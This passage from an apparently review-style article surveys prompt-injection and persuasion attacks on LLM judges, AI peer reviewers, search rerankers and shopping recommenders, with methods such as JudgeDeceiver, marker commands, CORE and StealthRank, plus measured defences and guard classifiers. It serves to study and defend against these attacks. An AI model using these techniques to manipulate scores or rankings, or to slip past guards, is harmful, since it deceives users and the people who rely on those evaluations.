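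Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, attacked the harder case, in which the judge picks the best of several answers. Their method, JudgeDeceiver, assumes that the attacker knows the question and the judge's prompt but not the rival answers. The attacker therefore has another model write plausible rivals and optimises a string against those, using the gradients of an open model. The string has to minimise a weighted sum of three losses. The main one is

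−log P(t | x, δ),

where t is the sentence in which the judge declares the attacker's answer the winner, x the judge's whole input and δ the string. A second loss concentrates on the single token that names the winning answer, and a third keeps the string from looking too unnatural. The method also moves the attacker's answer between positions during the search, so that the string doesn't depend on one place in the list.

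Later tests were less favourable to both attacks. On two judges with 3 billion parameters, Maloyan and colleagues measured success rates of 22.8% and 24.1% for JudgeDeceiver, better than a handwritten appeal but below the 31% to 32% of their own suffixes. In RobustJudge, Li and colleagues found that attacks that rely on a model's gradients or a vocabulary search transferred poorly and, on average, lowered the quality-adjusted scores of all four judges. A fixed template that was adapted from JudgeDeceiver and imitates the judge's reasoning was among the strongest attacks in the same tests. Every search had a limited budget, so an attacker who searches for longer might do better. But for now, an outsider who doesn't know which model is judging has little reason to use a string of odd tokens instead of a plain sentence.

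### Rewording without any instruction

An attacker can also leave out the command and improve only the presentation, most simply through rhetoric. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions from six mathematics benchmarks, and LLM judges raised their scores by up to 8% on average. Appeals to consistency distorted the scores most, and combining several techniques increased the effect. Larger models were not much more resistant, and pairwise judging did not solve the problem. The effect is small compared with a successful command, but judges should be hard to persuade in mathematics.

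An attacker with access to a reviewing model can search for wording that raises its scores. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (January 2026) describes a program that writes paraphrases of a paper's abstract, has a model review the paper with each one, and uses the earlier paraphrases and their scores as examples for the next round. The resulting papers got inflated scores that differed from those of human reviewers. Scores also rose on reviewing models that the attacker had not used.

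*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the RobustJudge team) tested a program that rewrites a paper's abstract to raise its score from an AI reviewer. The test used 80 rejected conference papers, half from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and half from a conference for papers written by AI. The program changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text, using three strategies: paraphrasing it without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims. In each of five rounds, it usually tried four versions, had the reviewing model write six reviews of each, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. This took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

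The team compared eight fresh reviews of each original paper with eight of its reworded version, and counted the attack as a success if the average rating rose by a statistically significant amount. With the best of the three strategies for each paper, the attack succeeded for about 38% of papers. Among those papers, the rating rose by an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain over all 80 would be roughly 0.5 and 0.3 points.

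Chance could account for part of the 38%. About 5% of ineffective rewordings pass the test, so a paper given three ineffective rewordings would pass at least once up to 14% of the time. The study's finding that more than 60% of papers got some increase is weak evidence, because two sets of eight noisy reviews often differ in the right direction by luck. One of the three strategies is also not neutral, because it exaggerates claims, and a human reviewer might well object to that. However, the most effective strategy was writing a new abstract, which was supposed to stay faithful to the paper.

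The gains were largest among papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. More than half of these got a significantly higher rating, compared with fewer than 30% of the borderline papers. Some of that gap would appear even if the abstracts had not changed, because papers with unusually low first ratings tend to score higher when rated again. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, although the experiments and results were the same as before. The new abstracts did not read more smoothly by the usual statistical measure. The reviewing model was apparently responding to how the abstract framed the work, and this also affected how it rated parts of the paper that had not changed.

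Results for published papers were weaker. Of 20 articles from *Nature Communications*, the rewriting strategy succeeded for four (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) with GPT 5.4 Mini. The GPT 5.4 Mini result is no better than chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract matters less in a longer article.

A filter that looks for commands cannot detect an abstract reworded to raise its score, because the text contains no commands. It also could not tell such rewording from honest editing, which many authors now do with the same models. A journal can prohibit hidden instructions and punish those it finds, but it can hardly prohibit authors from improving their abstracts.

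Text with no persuasive content can also change a deployed judge's scores. Li and colleagues tested PAI-Judge, an evaluation service from Alibaba Cloud, with one flawed answer. Several handwritten attacks and a search guided by the service's scores barely moved those scores. They then added long, repetitive and irrelevant text to the optimised answer. The average of the five subscores ranged from about 3 to 8 out of 10 depending on the length, although the errors remained. In the service's Plus version, the overall score fell to about 1 at two of the lengths, so an attacker would need several tries. The test covered only one answer, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

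### Changing the prompt or checking the input

A judge's owner can change its prompt without paying for more model calls, and the choice of prompt greatly affects how often attacks succeed. In RobustJudge's translation comparisons, no template was safest for every model. An attack that falsely presents the task as complete succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with the simplest template and 96.25% of the time with a more detailed one called Arena-Hard. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack never succeeded with Arena-Hard but succeeded 73.33% of the time with a template from Google.

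Li and colleagues then searched for a better template by changing one component at a time, such as the role description or the criteria, and keeping whatever lowered the attack success rate. The resulting template tells the judge to write its own translation first, compare both candidates with it, correct errors and explain its preference before stating it. The average success rate of three attacks on Mistral-7B fell to 17.5%, from between 40% and 62% with the older templates. But OpenChat-3.5, the model used for the search, did slightly worse with the new template than with Arena-Hard's or Google's, so the claim that it consistently outperforms existing templates is too strong. The strongest attack still succeeded against Mistral-7B 38.33% of the time, and nobody adapted the attacks to the new template. An owner should test several templates on the exact model in use, and test again when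 the model changes.

Input checks are meant to catch an attack before it reaches the judge. A common check measures *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Raina and colleagues tested this check on a set of texts, half of which contained one of their universal attack phrases. Its best F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of attacks found, were between 0.70 and 0.82. Flagging every text in such a set would score 0.67, so at the lower end the check was barely better than flagging everything. Shi and colleagues found two perplexity checks and one other type of detector insufficient against JudgeDeceiver.

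RobustJudge also measured how much defences harm honest users, again on translation. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. The last column gives the share of honest answers that each detector accepted, or how well each of the other defences preserved the judge's normal scores.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Honest evaluation preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
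| Perplexity filter on short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second LLM as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters, repeated or added instructions | 61–64% | 92–93% |

None of the defences stopped many attacks without doing a lot of damage to honest users. Li and colleagues consider the second LLM the best compromise, but it rejected a third of the honest answers. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 honest applications would get more than 3,000 false alarms. The results varied widely between languages, so the exact rates may not carry over to other tasks.

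Paraphrasing the submission before it reaches the judge is a more natural defence against attacks that work through wording. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that this partly undid the gains. Raina and colleagues object to such defences in general, because a paraphrase also changes fluency and style, which the judge may be meant to assess. That may be acceptable when the judge is scoring scientific soundness, but in an essay the paraphrase would replace much of what the judge has to grade.

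### When a committee helps

The remaining defense is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict, or the median if they give scores. Maloyan and Namiot found that this made attacks much less successful. Adaptive search succeeded 26.8% of the time against committees of five models with different architectures and 19.3% of the time against committees of seven. The plain command succeeded 18.7% and 12.4% of the time, respectively.

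Maloyan's thesis describes this as a reduction of 47 to 55 points, measured from Gemma-3-4B, the weakest single judge. Compared with Claude-3-Opus, the strongest, the reduction is 16 to 24 points. A committee of three let through 39.4% of attacks, only slightly fewer than the 42.9% for Claude-3-Opus alone. Most owners would do better to replace a weak judge before considering a committee.

The thesis also ranks committees above filters, but the figures it uses, 19.3% for seven models and 42.1% for three filters combined, aren't comparable. In the original experiments, 42.1% was the share of adaptive-search texts that the filters missed, and a text that gets past the filters still has to fool the judge. Adaptive search fooled the five judges 59% of the time on average. If texts that escape the filters are about as effective as the rest, about 25% would get past both the filters and the judge,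 close to the result for a committee of five.

The usual argument for committees is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that each of n judges falls for an attack with probability p, independently of the others, and that n is odd. The probability that a majority falls for it is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With seven judges and p = 30%, the committee falls for the attack about 13% of the time. With p = 70%, it does so about 87% of the time, so voting makes matters worse. Under adaptive search, only GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus had a p below one half. The thesis acknowledges this and concludes that the theorem does not explain the measured gains.

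The thesis offers a different explanation, that an attack tuned to one model works less well on others. In the transfer tests, texts from adaptive search that had worked on one open model also worked on another open model 58.3% of the time, but worked on GPT-4 or Claude-3-Opus only 35.2% of the time. A majority of the committee can therefore resist an attack that succeeds on the model it was tuned to. This probably explains only part of the gain. If the committee of five consisted of the five judges in the table and their errors were independent, these transfer rates would still give the attacker a majority about half the time, not 26.8%. Maloyan and Namiot describe the committees only as varied combinations of sizes and architectures, so the rest of the gain remains unexplained.

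Committees help least when their members share a weakness. Maloyan and Namiot found that committees of related models were significantly easier to fool than mixed ones. The plain command transferred between open models 62.6% of the time, so the same sentence may well fool several small open models. Rewording is harder for a committee to guard against, because models from different developers seem to rate similar prose highly. Li and colleagues found that abstracts tuned for GPT 5.4 Mini also raised ratings from Gemini 3 Flash, and vice versa. The attack succeeded less often after such a transfer, but the gains were about as large when it did. They expect an abstract to transfer better if it is tuned on several models at once, which is how an attacker would prepare for a committee. Maloyan and Namiot don't describe an attack of that kind on their committees.

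## Can a document put itself at the top of a ranking?

A manipulated document can influence a reranker only if the search engine retrieves it first, whereas an LLM judge receives whatever people submit. Early reranking experiments skipped the search step, and their success rates are much higher than those of tests that include it.

### Three stages from query to answer

Systems that answer questions from documents usually work in three stages. The *retriever* compares the query with every document in a collection, so it uses a fast method. Keyword search, typically with a formula called BM25, favours documents that contain the query's words, especially the rarer ones. Dense retrieval turns the query and each document into a list of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, so it can also match different words with similar meanings. The *reranker* then reads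 the best candidates, perhaps ten or a hundred, and reorders them. The *generator*, a language model, writes the answer from the first few documents.

An LLM reranker receives a prompt containing the query and several documents with labels such as A and B, and it answers with labels. In the pairwise and setwise formats, each answer names only one document, and a sorting algorithm combines many answers into a ranking. Competing documents share a prompt in these formats and in listwise ranking, so a sentence in one document can change how the model treats the others.

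### Two commands that point to a marker

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the two injections that most later work on rerankers uses. Both add an unusual string, called a marker, to the document being promoted. One of them, decision objective hijacking, replaces the ranking task by telling the model to output the label of the passage that contains the marker. Spotting a string is easier than judging relevance, and the answer still has the form the software expects, but the attacker has to know that form.

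Decision criteria hijacking redefines relevance by declaring that a passage with the marker is the most relevant, whatever it contains. It doesn't mention labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know the answer format. Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat.

In the replication, Yin and colleagues used passages from the TREC Deep Learning collections, in which people have graded many passages for relevance to web search queries. They ran 4,096 instances for each combination of model, ranking format, injection and collection. The table gives success rates for the 2019 collection with the injection at the end of the passage.

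| Reranker | Task replaced, pairwise | Relevance redefined, pairwise | Relevance redefined, setwise | Relevance redefined, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
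| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Most of these figures are close to the original ones. The exception is the task-replacing command in listwise ranking, which the table omits because an error in its original wording made models give invalid answers.

Pairwise ranking offered almost no protection, whereas LLM judges were harder to attack when they compared two texts than when they scored one. The marker may explain part of the difference, because a command with a marker can identify its own passage regardless of where the passage appears or what it competes against. The universal phrases that Raina and colleagues tested on judges had to make a text look better than an unknown rival.

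Larger models were usually more vulnerable, most clearly when the injection redefined relevance. One plausible reason is that applying the new definition requires understanding it. But the trend has exceptions. The redefinition worked on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, in 75.3% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the next larger one, and Gemma-3-27B was less vulnerable than Gemma-3-12B.

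Yin and colleagues point out that the original study also contains a counterexample. Qian and colleagues took the top ten Google results for a handful of queries and added text redefining relevance to the end of whichever page the model ranked last. With Llama-3-8B, the page rose by 2.1 to 4.7 places on average, depending on how they worded the ranking prompt, but with the larger Llama-3-70B it rose by only 0.8 to 2.3. Both models were far less affected on these full web pages than the rerankers in the table were on short passages.

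Document length may be one reason success rates vary. The replication also covered four specialised collections, and attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words. They succeeded more often on TREC-COVID (161 words) than on Touché-2020 (292 words). A command makes up more of a short text, so it may get more of the model's attention. SciFact is an exception, with shorter documents than Touché-2020 but lower success rates, and Yin and colleagues suspect this is because its documents are graded simply as relevant or not. If length does matter, product listings are more vulnerable than long articles.

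### What happens to a whole page of results

A high success rate in comparisons of two or four passages doesn't say how much worse the search results get. Yin and colleagues measured that with nDCG@10, a standard score for the first ten results. If gᵢ is the gain from the document in place i, which is larger for more relevant documents, then

DCG@10 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over places 1 to 10.

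nDCG@10 is a ranking's DCG@10 divided by the DCG@10 of the best possible ordering, so it runs from 0 to 1. For a query with only one relevant document, the score is 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower.

In the test, BM25 found candidates for each query and the LLM reranked the best 100, choosing among four at a time. BM25 alone scored 0.506, and reranking with Qwen3-14B raised the score to 0.746. When the candidates contained the task-replacing command, the score fell to 0.140, much worse than using BM25 without a reranker. The same attack barely affected Flan-T5-XL, an older model, whose score went from 0.695 to 0.691.

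This is a worst case, because the experimenters put the command into every candidate that people had graded as irrelevant and left the relevant ones clean. A real attacker would have to know which pages the search will find and which of those are irrelevant, and control all the irrelevant ones. Yin and colleagues say these conditions are unlikely in practice. The result also doesn't show what a single attacker would gain, because dozens of documents with the same command compete for ten places, like the job applicants who all inject prompts in the experiments by Baxi and colleagues.

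The finding that more capable rerankers lose more should also be interpreted carefully, because they start from higher scores. Averaged over both injections and two positions in the passage, Qwen3-32B fell by 0.47, from 0.72 to about 0.25, and Qwen3-0.6B fell by 0.30, from 0.55 to about 0.25.

Nobody has established why Flan-T5 resists injection. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input, with each token able to draw on the text before and after it, and another part writes the answer. The other rerankers are decoder-only models, in which a token can draw only on the text before it. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions keeps a command near the end of the prompt from getting too much weight, and that Flan-T5's training, which included restoring missing stretches of text, helps it detect text that doesn't fit. The comparison didn't isolate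 the effect of architecture, because Flan-T5 also differs from the newer models in its training data and in how developers trained it to follow instructions.

Other results suggest that the protection is narrow. Raina and colleagues pushed the scores from the same model, Flan-T5-XL, close to the maximum with only four words. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prompt injection inflated the relevance scores from monoT5, another encoder-decoder reranker. Flan-T5 also failed to produce valid listwise rankings, even from clean documents. Flan-T5 may be a sensible choice against these two commands, but no one has yet adapted an attack to it in the pairwise or setwise format.

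### One altered product in a complete pipeline

Many tests of attacks on product recommendations start even later in the pipeline than the replication, giving the altered text directly to the generator. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *frozen context*, because the experimenter fixes the list of documents before altering one of them. In a real system, the alteration changes how well the document matches the query, so the retriever may no longer find it.

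The four researchers, who had also done the replication, therefore built a complete pipeline and re-indexed the collection after each alteration. They used a product-search collection from Amazon, with 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever. The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, which passed five to the generator, which recommended three. Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and generator. In the main test, they altered one product per query, which the reranker had originally ranked tenth, too low to reach the generator without an attack.

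They compared seven attacks. One was the command that redefines relevance. Three had a language model write the added text and improve it using the system's responses. Two of these are variants of CORE, a method from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). One variant writes an argument for ranking the product first, and the other writes the same argument as a customer review. The third, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), generates many versions of the text, keeps the best and writes new versions from those. The remaining three attacks, RAF, StealthRank and STS, used gradients to choose tokens. The table averages the results for the two retrievers.

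| Added text | Reaches the reranker | Reaches the generator | Recommended | Recommended with frozen context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE, argument | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| CORE, review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| StealthRank | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| STS | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

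The command lost ground at every stage. Out of 100 products that carried it, 59 still reached the reranker, about 20 reached the generator and 15 ended up in the answer. As a product of the rates at each stage, that is

0.593 × 0.346 × 0.720 ≈ 0.148.

Much of the damage happened at retrieval. The command is the same for every product and unrelated to the query, so it dilutes the words and meaning that made the product match. BM25 dropped about half of these products and the dense retriever about a third.

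The second factor is also low. Only 35% of the products that got through retrieval reached the reranker's top five, compared with 69% in the frozen context. Position probably explains part of this gap. In a separate test, the reranker put the product with the command in its top three 66% of the time when that product was tenth in the prompt, but only 31% when it was sixth. The frozen context always puts the altered product tenth, whereas a retriever may put it anywhere.

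The products' low starting rank also matters. Yin and colleagues instead altered the product in sixth place, the highest-ranked one that is not passed to the generator. The command then succeeded 29% of the time, text written by a language model 56% to 70%, and gradient-optimised text 2.5% to 4.5%.

### How a reranker can help the attacker

The reranker, which assesses search results more closely before they reach the generator, often made attacks stronger. When it could change only the order of the ten retrieved products, adding it raised the share of altered products that the generator recommended by 16.5 percentage points on average.

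The two models respond to position in opposite ways, which explains part of the effect. The reranker was easier to influence when the altered product came late in its prompt, while the generator favoured altered products that came early. An altered product at the bottom of the retrieved list is therefore well placed to influence the reranker, which moves it to the top, where the generator is most likely to recommend it. In the frozen context, products carrying the command rose from tenth to about fourth place on average, more than with any other attack. But the retriever would have dropped four in ten of those products before they reached the reranker. Tests with a fixed list miss these losses while still counting the reranker's help.

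Passing on only the top five products after reranking, instead of all ten, lowered the attacks' success rate by 4.6 points on average. TAP's rate fell the most, by 17 points, because the reranker often moved its products up only to somewhere between sixth and tenth place. The command's rate hardly changed, since it usually either got its product into the top five or failed altogether.

A ranker's owner can't easily remove its position preference with instructions. *Ranked by Position* (2026), which treats the order of candidates as something an attacker can exploit, tested a listwise recommender with five differently worded instructions to ignore that order and found that they had little effect.

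Text written by a language model does well because it stays on the subject. The argument version of CORE did slightly better in the full pipeline than in the frozen context, 53.5% against 49.5%. It repeats the shopper's query several times, which raises its score with retrievers, and the dense retriever kept 98.5% of these products. This assumes that the seller knows the query. Real sellers can guess common searches, but text built around one query may work less well for others.

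An attacker can also write a document to suit the reranker. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) derives four rules from the kinds of text that rerankers prefer: state the answer directly, sound authoritative, give supporting context and keep to the point. A language model that follows these rules can write a false document without access to the reranker. As the title indicates, a reranker makes such poisoning harder but doesn't prevent it. Good honest writing follows much the same rules, so a system can hardly penalise documents for following them.

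### Near-certain success and 15%

The replication tested whether rerankers obey a command in a document they are already reading, and several models almost always did. The pipeline study measured how often one altered document gets from the collection into the answer. Most commands can fail to get their document that far even if the reranker obeys nearly every command it reads.

A larger reranker might raise the success rate above 15% by promoting more of the products that survive retrieval. The pipeline used Qwen3-8B in the listwise format. In the replication, redefining relevance in that format put the injected passage first in 38% of lists with Qwen3-8B and 97% with Qwen3-14B. If the reranker promoted every product that survived retrieval and the generator recommended them all, success would reach 59%. An attacker might raise that limit too by surrounding the command with words from likely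 queries.

The figures would also be lower in real shops because the test described each product only by its title and bullet points, while a shop can use ratings and sales, which are harder to fake. The results come from one model and one kind of search. Yin and colleagues found that a guard classifier trained on examples of these attacks recognised most of them.

Retrieval explains little of the gap between this study and the one that introduced CORE. Jin and colleagues reported that their best text put a product first 80.3% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude-4 and Grok-3, starting from last place in a fixed list of ten. In the pipeline study, about half of the products reached the top three. Even with a frozen context, CORE got only 50% to 55% of its products recommended in that study, so most of the difference must come from the models, the products and the rest of the set-up.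 Jin and colleagues tuned each text with the same model that ranked the products, so they could test it on the system they were attacking.

### Why optimised product text rarely works

Gradient-optimised text failed even with a frozen context, although its inventors had reported strong results. StealthRank is the clearest case. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, search for text that minimises

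λ₁E_rank + λ₂E_flu + λ₃E_ngram.

The first term is low when the text makes the model likely to begin its answer with the target product. The second term rewards fluent language, and the third penalises phrases such as "top choice" that a filter could catch. The λs set the terms' relative weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the target product's average rank in a list of ten was 1.46.

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* retested StealthRank on the same model, with a similar set of products in random order. The average rank was 5.20 for cameras, 6.68 for books and 7.34 for coffee machines. Since random placement gives 5.5, the text did little or nothing for cameras and may have hurt the other two. *StealthRank* reports that the products were in random order in the original test too, while the later paper describes the target as always last.

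One likely cause of the weak results is that StealthRank adjusts continuous numbers representing the text and converts them into tokens only at the end, which can undo much of what the search achieved. In one example, the target book fell from first place after 299 steps to ninth after 999, even though the numerical objective kept improving.

The rival method, RAF (Rank Anything First), avoids the conversion by choosing actual tokens one at a time. For each position, it shortlists tokens by their gradients, then weighs how much each raises the target's rank against how naturally it continues the text. This improved the target's average rank on Llama-3.1-8B to between 3.26 and 4.43. Text tuned on that model also worked on three other small open models, but on GPT-5.1 the target's average rank was 5.76, no better than chance.

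The largest comparison so far is *GEO-Bench*, which tested 15 methods on 729 products, web pages and other items. Nimase and colleagues gave every method the same ranking prompt and took the target's median rank over ten random orders. They measured the gain as

(rank before − rank after) / (L − 1),

where L is the length of the list, so a move from last to first counts as 1. The three gradient methods gained between 0.013 and 0.031, at most about a quarter of a place in a list of ten. RAF did better on one of the five datasets, with a gain of 0.18. The six best rewriting styles, for which a language model simply made the description more authoritative or added things like statistics, gained 0.079 to 0.125, or roughly one place. TAP gained the most.

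Access to the model's weights thus helped less than feedback from the system in use. The gradient methods tuned their text to one ranking prompt, and the test used another, as a real platform would. Plain persuasive language kept more of its effect when the prompt changed. Nimase and colleagues also found that the evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain five-fold, so success rates from different papers are a poor basis for comparing attacks. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the disappointing retests, since Xiyang Hu, who co-invented StealthRank, also co-authored RAF and *GEO-Bench*.

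### Editing one page in real search results

Commercial assistants now search the web and recommend restaurants, hotels or tours from the pages they find. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing one of those pages could move a chosen business to first place, usually one that the original answer had left out. They asked two production models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for recommendations in four categories and saved the pages that each model's web search found. They then edited the saved copy of one page and gave the whole set back to the model in the same order.

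An attacking model made the edits. In each trial, it had to use one of 23 techniques and could try up to 20 times, seeing the new ranking after every attempt. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in only 12 of them on the first attempt. The business never came first in 160 runs with unedited pages. When the team replayed the successful edits in fresh sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time overall (93.6% with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet).

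The 50% success rate combines two rounds of tests. Across all 23 techniques, 43.5% of trials on the first two queries succeeded. Eight techniques that did well in that round then succeeded in 68.8% of trials on two new queries. The trials are also not independent, because they come from eight combinations of query and model, whose success rates ranged from 26% to 100%.

In a page's visible text, invented rankings and similar claims succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions to the model succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes identified the instructions and the page containing them. Neither model consistently treated the claims as manipulation, since they look like ordinary web content. The most effective edits were therefore data injection by the usual definitions, like the hidden skills in résumés.

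In one trial, the attacker edited a tour operator's own website, changing only link titles and image descriptions, which visitors rarely see. Adding general praise there got the operator an honourable mention. The attacker then noticed that the model relied on review counts and star ratings for the operator's rivals, and invented matching figures for the operator. The operator moved up to second place, in an answer that attributed the figures to the company's marketing, and later to first, in an answer that presented them as fact.

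Sonnet was harder to manipulate than the smaller Haiku. When Sonnet did the ranking, edits developed on Haiku put the business first only about 20% of the time. Edits developed on Sonnet always worked on Haiku, though the team could test this for only one query. So the rule that larger models are more vulnerable doesn't hold for every attack and model family. Size may not be the cause of the difference, however, because the two models also ran with different settings, including how much they reasoned before answering.

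Caville and colleagues kept the sources fixed, so this is another frozen-context test, though a real search had found the pages. It doesn't show whether the search would still find a page after it was edited. The pipeline results suggest that it often would, because the winning edits add claims about the subject of the query instead of an unrelated command. Six of the eight edited pages were independent blogs or guides, so a business would also need a cooperative publisher or a site that accepts contributions.

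## Can a guard classifier be trusted with text written to pass it?

A shop or search engine could put a guard classifier in front of its reranker and drop any document that looks manipulated. But the guard is itself a scorer, and an attacker who knows about it will write text to fool both the guard and the reranker. The guard also has to let honest documents through, which is hard because nearly everything it checks is honest.

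### How guards are built

The design that needs the least computing power is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, has only 86 million parameters. Such a classifier turns the text into a list of numbers and computes a label from them, without generating any text. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) measured a delay of 0.04 seconds per prompt for these classifiers on a laptop chip. They think the classifiers miss attacks whose purpose emerges only from the whole text, because compressing a long text into one list of numbers loses information.

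Other owners prompt a general LLM to act as the guard. They give it a written policy and ask for a verdict, and can change the policy without training. Each check requires an extra model call, which took between 1.4 and 5.9 seconds in GovTech's tests. Some developers sell or publish LLMs trained specifically for this job, such as Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

Both designs usually check one text at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an *exchange classifier*, which reads input and output together. It checks the user's prompt first, then keeps checking the answer as the main model writes it. Their version, an LLM trained for the task at Anthropic, needed about 50% more computing than separate input and output classifiers. The design suits chatbots better than scorers, because a scorer's output is often just a number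 or a label, which gives the guard little information.

### Why a guard can miss what it should catch

An LLM prompted as a guard reads its policy and the suspicious text in one input, so it can follow instructions in the text, as an LLM judge can. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that detectors built on generative LLMs inherit the vulnerability they are supposed to remove. A classifier that outputs only a label avoids this problem but can still misjudge the text.

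A guard can also fail because it interprets a text differently from the model it protects. Owners usually choose a guard much smaller than the main model to save money, so the main model may be able to interpret text that the guard cannot. The two may also receive different material. Cunningham and colleagues found that their earlier output classifier, which read answers without the prompts, let through some answers whose meaning depended on the prompt. Document guards can lack context too. In the résumé study, detectors that read only the extracted text could not tell hidden skills from visible ones. Dedicated evasion studies, some of which Datta and colleagues and Le and colleagues cite, have got text past deployed guards and published defences.

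A guard can correctly detect an injection and still discard useful text, because most guards accept or reject a text as a whole. Datta and colleagues give the example of a 50-page financial report discarded because of one injected sentence. Their alternative, SONAR, removes individual sentences, using a small model trained to decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. SONAR compares each sentence with the owner's instruction and the surrounding text, then cuts the ones that don't fit, along with closely related neighbours. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of injected instructions to nearly zero. It would probably be less effective against data injection, because an invented skill or star rating fits the scorer's task.

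### Commands and fluent text

Yin and colleagues tested four guards on the altered products from their ranking pipeline. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are attacks) with *recall* (the share of attacks that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only if both are high. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged texts that are clean, or 1 − precision.

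The table gives F1 on a test set with equal numbers of altered and clean products.

| Added text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 95.6% | 21.0% | 1.5% | 98.6% |
| CORE, argument | 0.0% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 98.6% |
| CORE, review | 0.5% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| TAP | 0.0% | 19.7% | 42.3% | 95.4% |
| RAF | 1.0% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 90.4% |
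| StealthRank | 5.8% | 25.7% | 1.0% | 98.4% |
| STS | 80.6% | 73.8% | 1.5% | 98.6% |

Prompt Guard 2 never flagged a clean product. It caught commands and most STS text, which Yin and colleagues attribute to explicit injection markers in both, but it missed nearly all the fluent text written by a language model. A shop using it would have blocked the command, which got a product recommended about 15% of the time in the full pipeline, but let through the three attacks that succeeded 40% to 54% of the time. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard did badly almost everywhere, probably because their developers trained them mainly to recognise harmful content, which doesn't include boastful product descriptions.

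Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard 2 further on altered and clean products from 104 queries, and its average F1 rose to 96.9%. The new guard detected all seven types of attack but missed some individual texts, although they write that it detects every attack. Its F1 scores and false discovery rates together imply that it caught about 94% of the TAP texts and 85% of the RAF texts.

The guard's training data included all seven attacks, though with other queries, so the test doesn't show how the guard would handle a new kind of attack. CORE's texts follow a template, which makes them easy to learn. No attacker adapted their text to the new guard. The clean products were the original listings, so the test also doesn't show whether the guard would flag a lively description that an honest seller had an LLM write.

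### When attacks are rare

The fine-tuned guard did worse on a more realistic mix, in which about one product in ten was an attack. Its average F1 fell to 81.2%, and its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that were wrong, rose from about 3% to 29%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the mix rather than to a guard that flags too much, and the mix does explain most of the rise. In the balanced test, the guard flagged about 2.8% of clean products. At that rate, with nine clean products for every attack, about 20% of its flags would be wrong. The rest of the rise must come from the guard flagging a larger share of clean products in this set, or from slightly fewer attacks than one in ten.

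The problem gets worse as attacks become rarer. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and 1% of them contain an attack, roughly the rate in the résumé study. A guard that catches 98% of attacks and flags 2.8% of clean texts gives these results:

- Of 100 attacks, it flags 98.
- Of 9,900 clean applications, it flags about 277.
- Of 375 flags in total, 98 are right, or about 26 in 100.

In general, if π is the share of texts that are attacks, r the recall and f the share of clean texts that the guard flags, then

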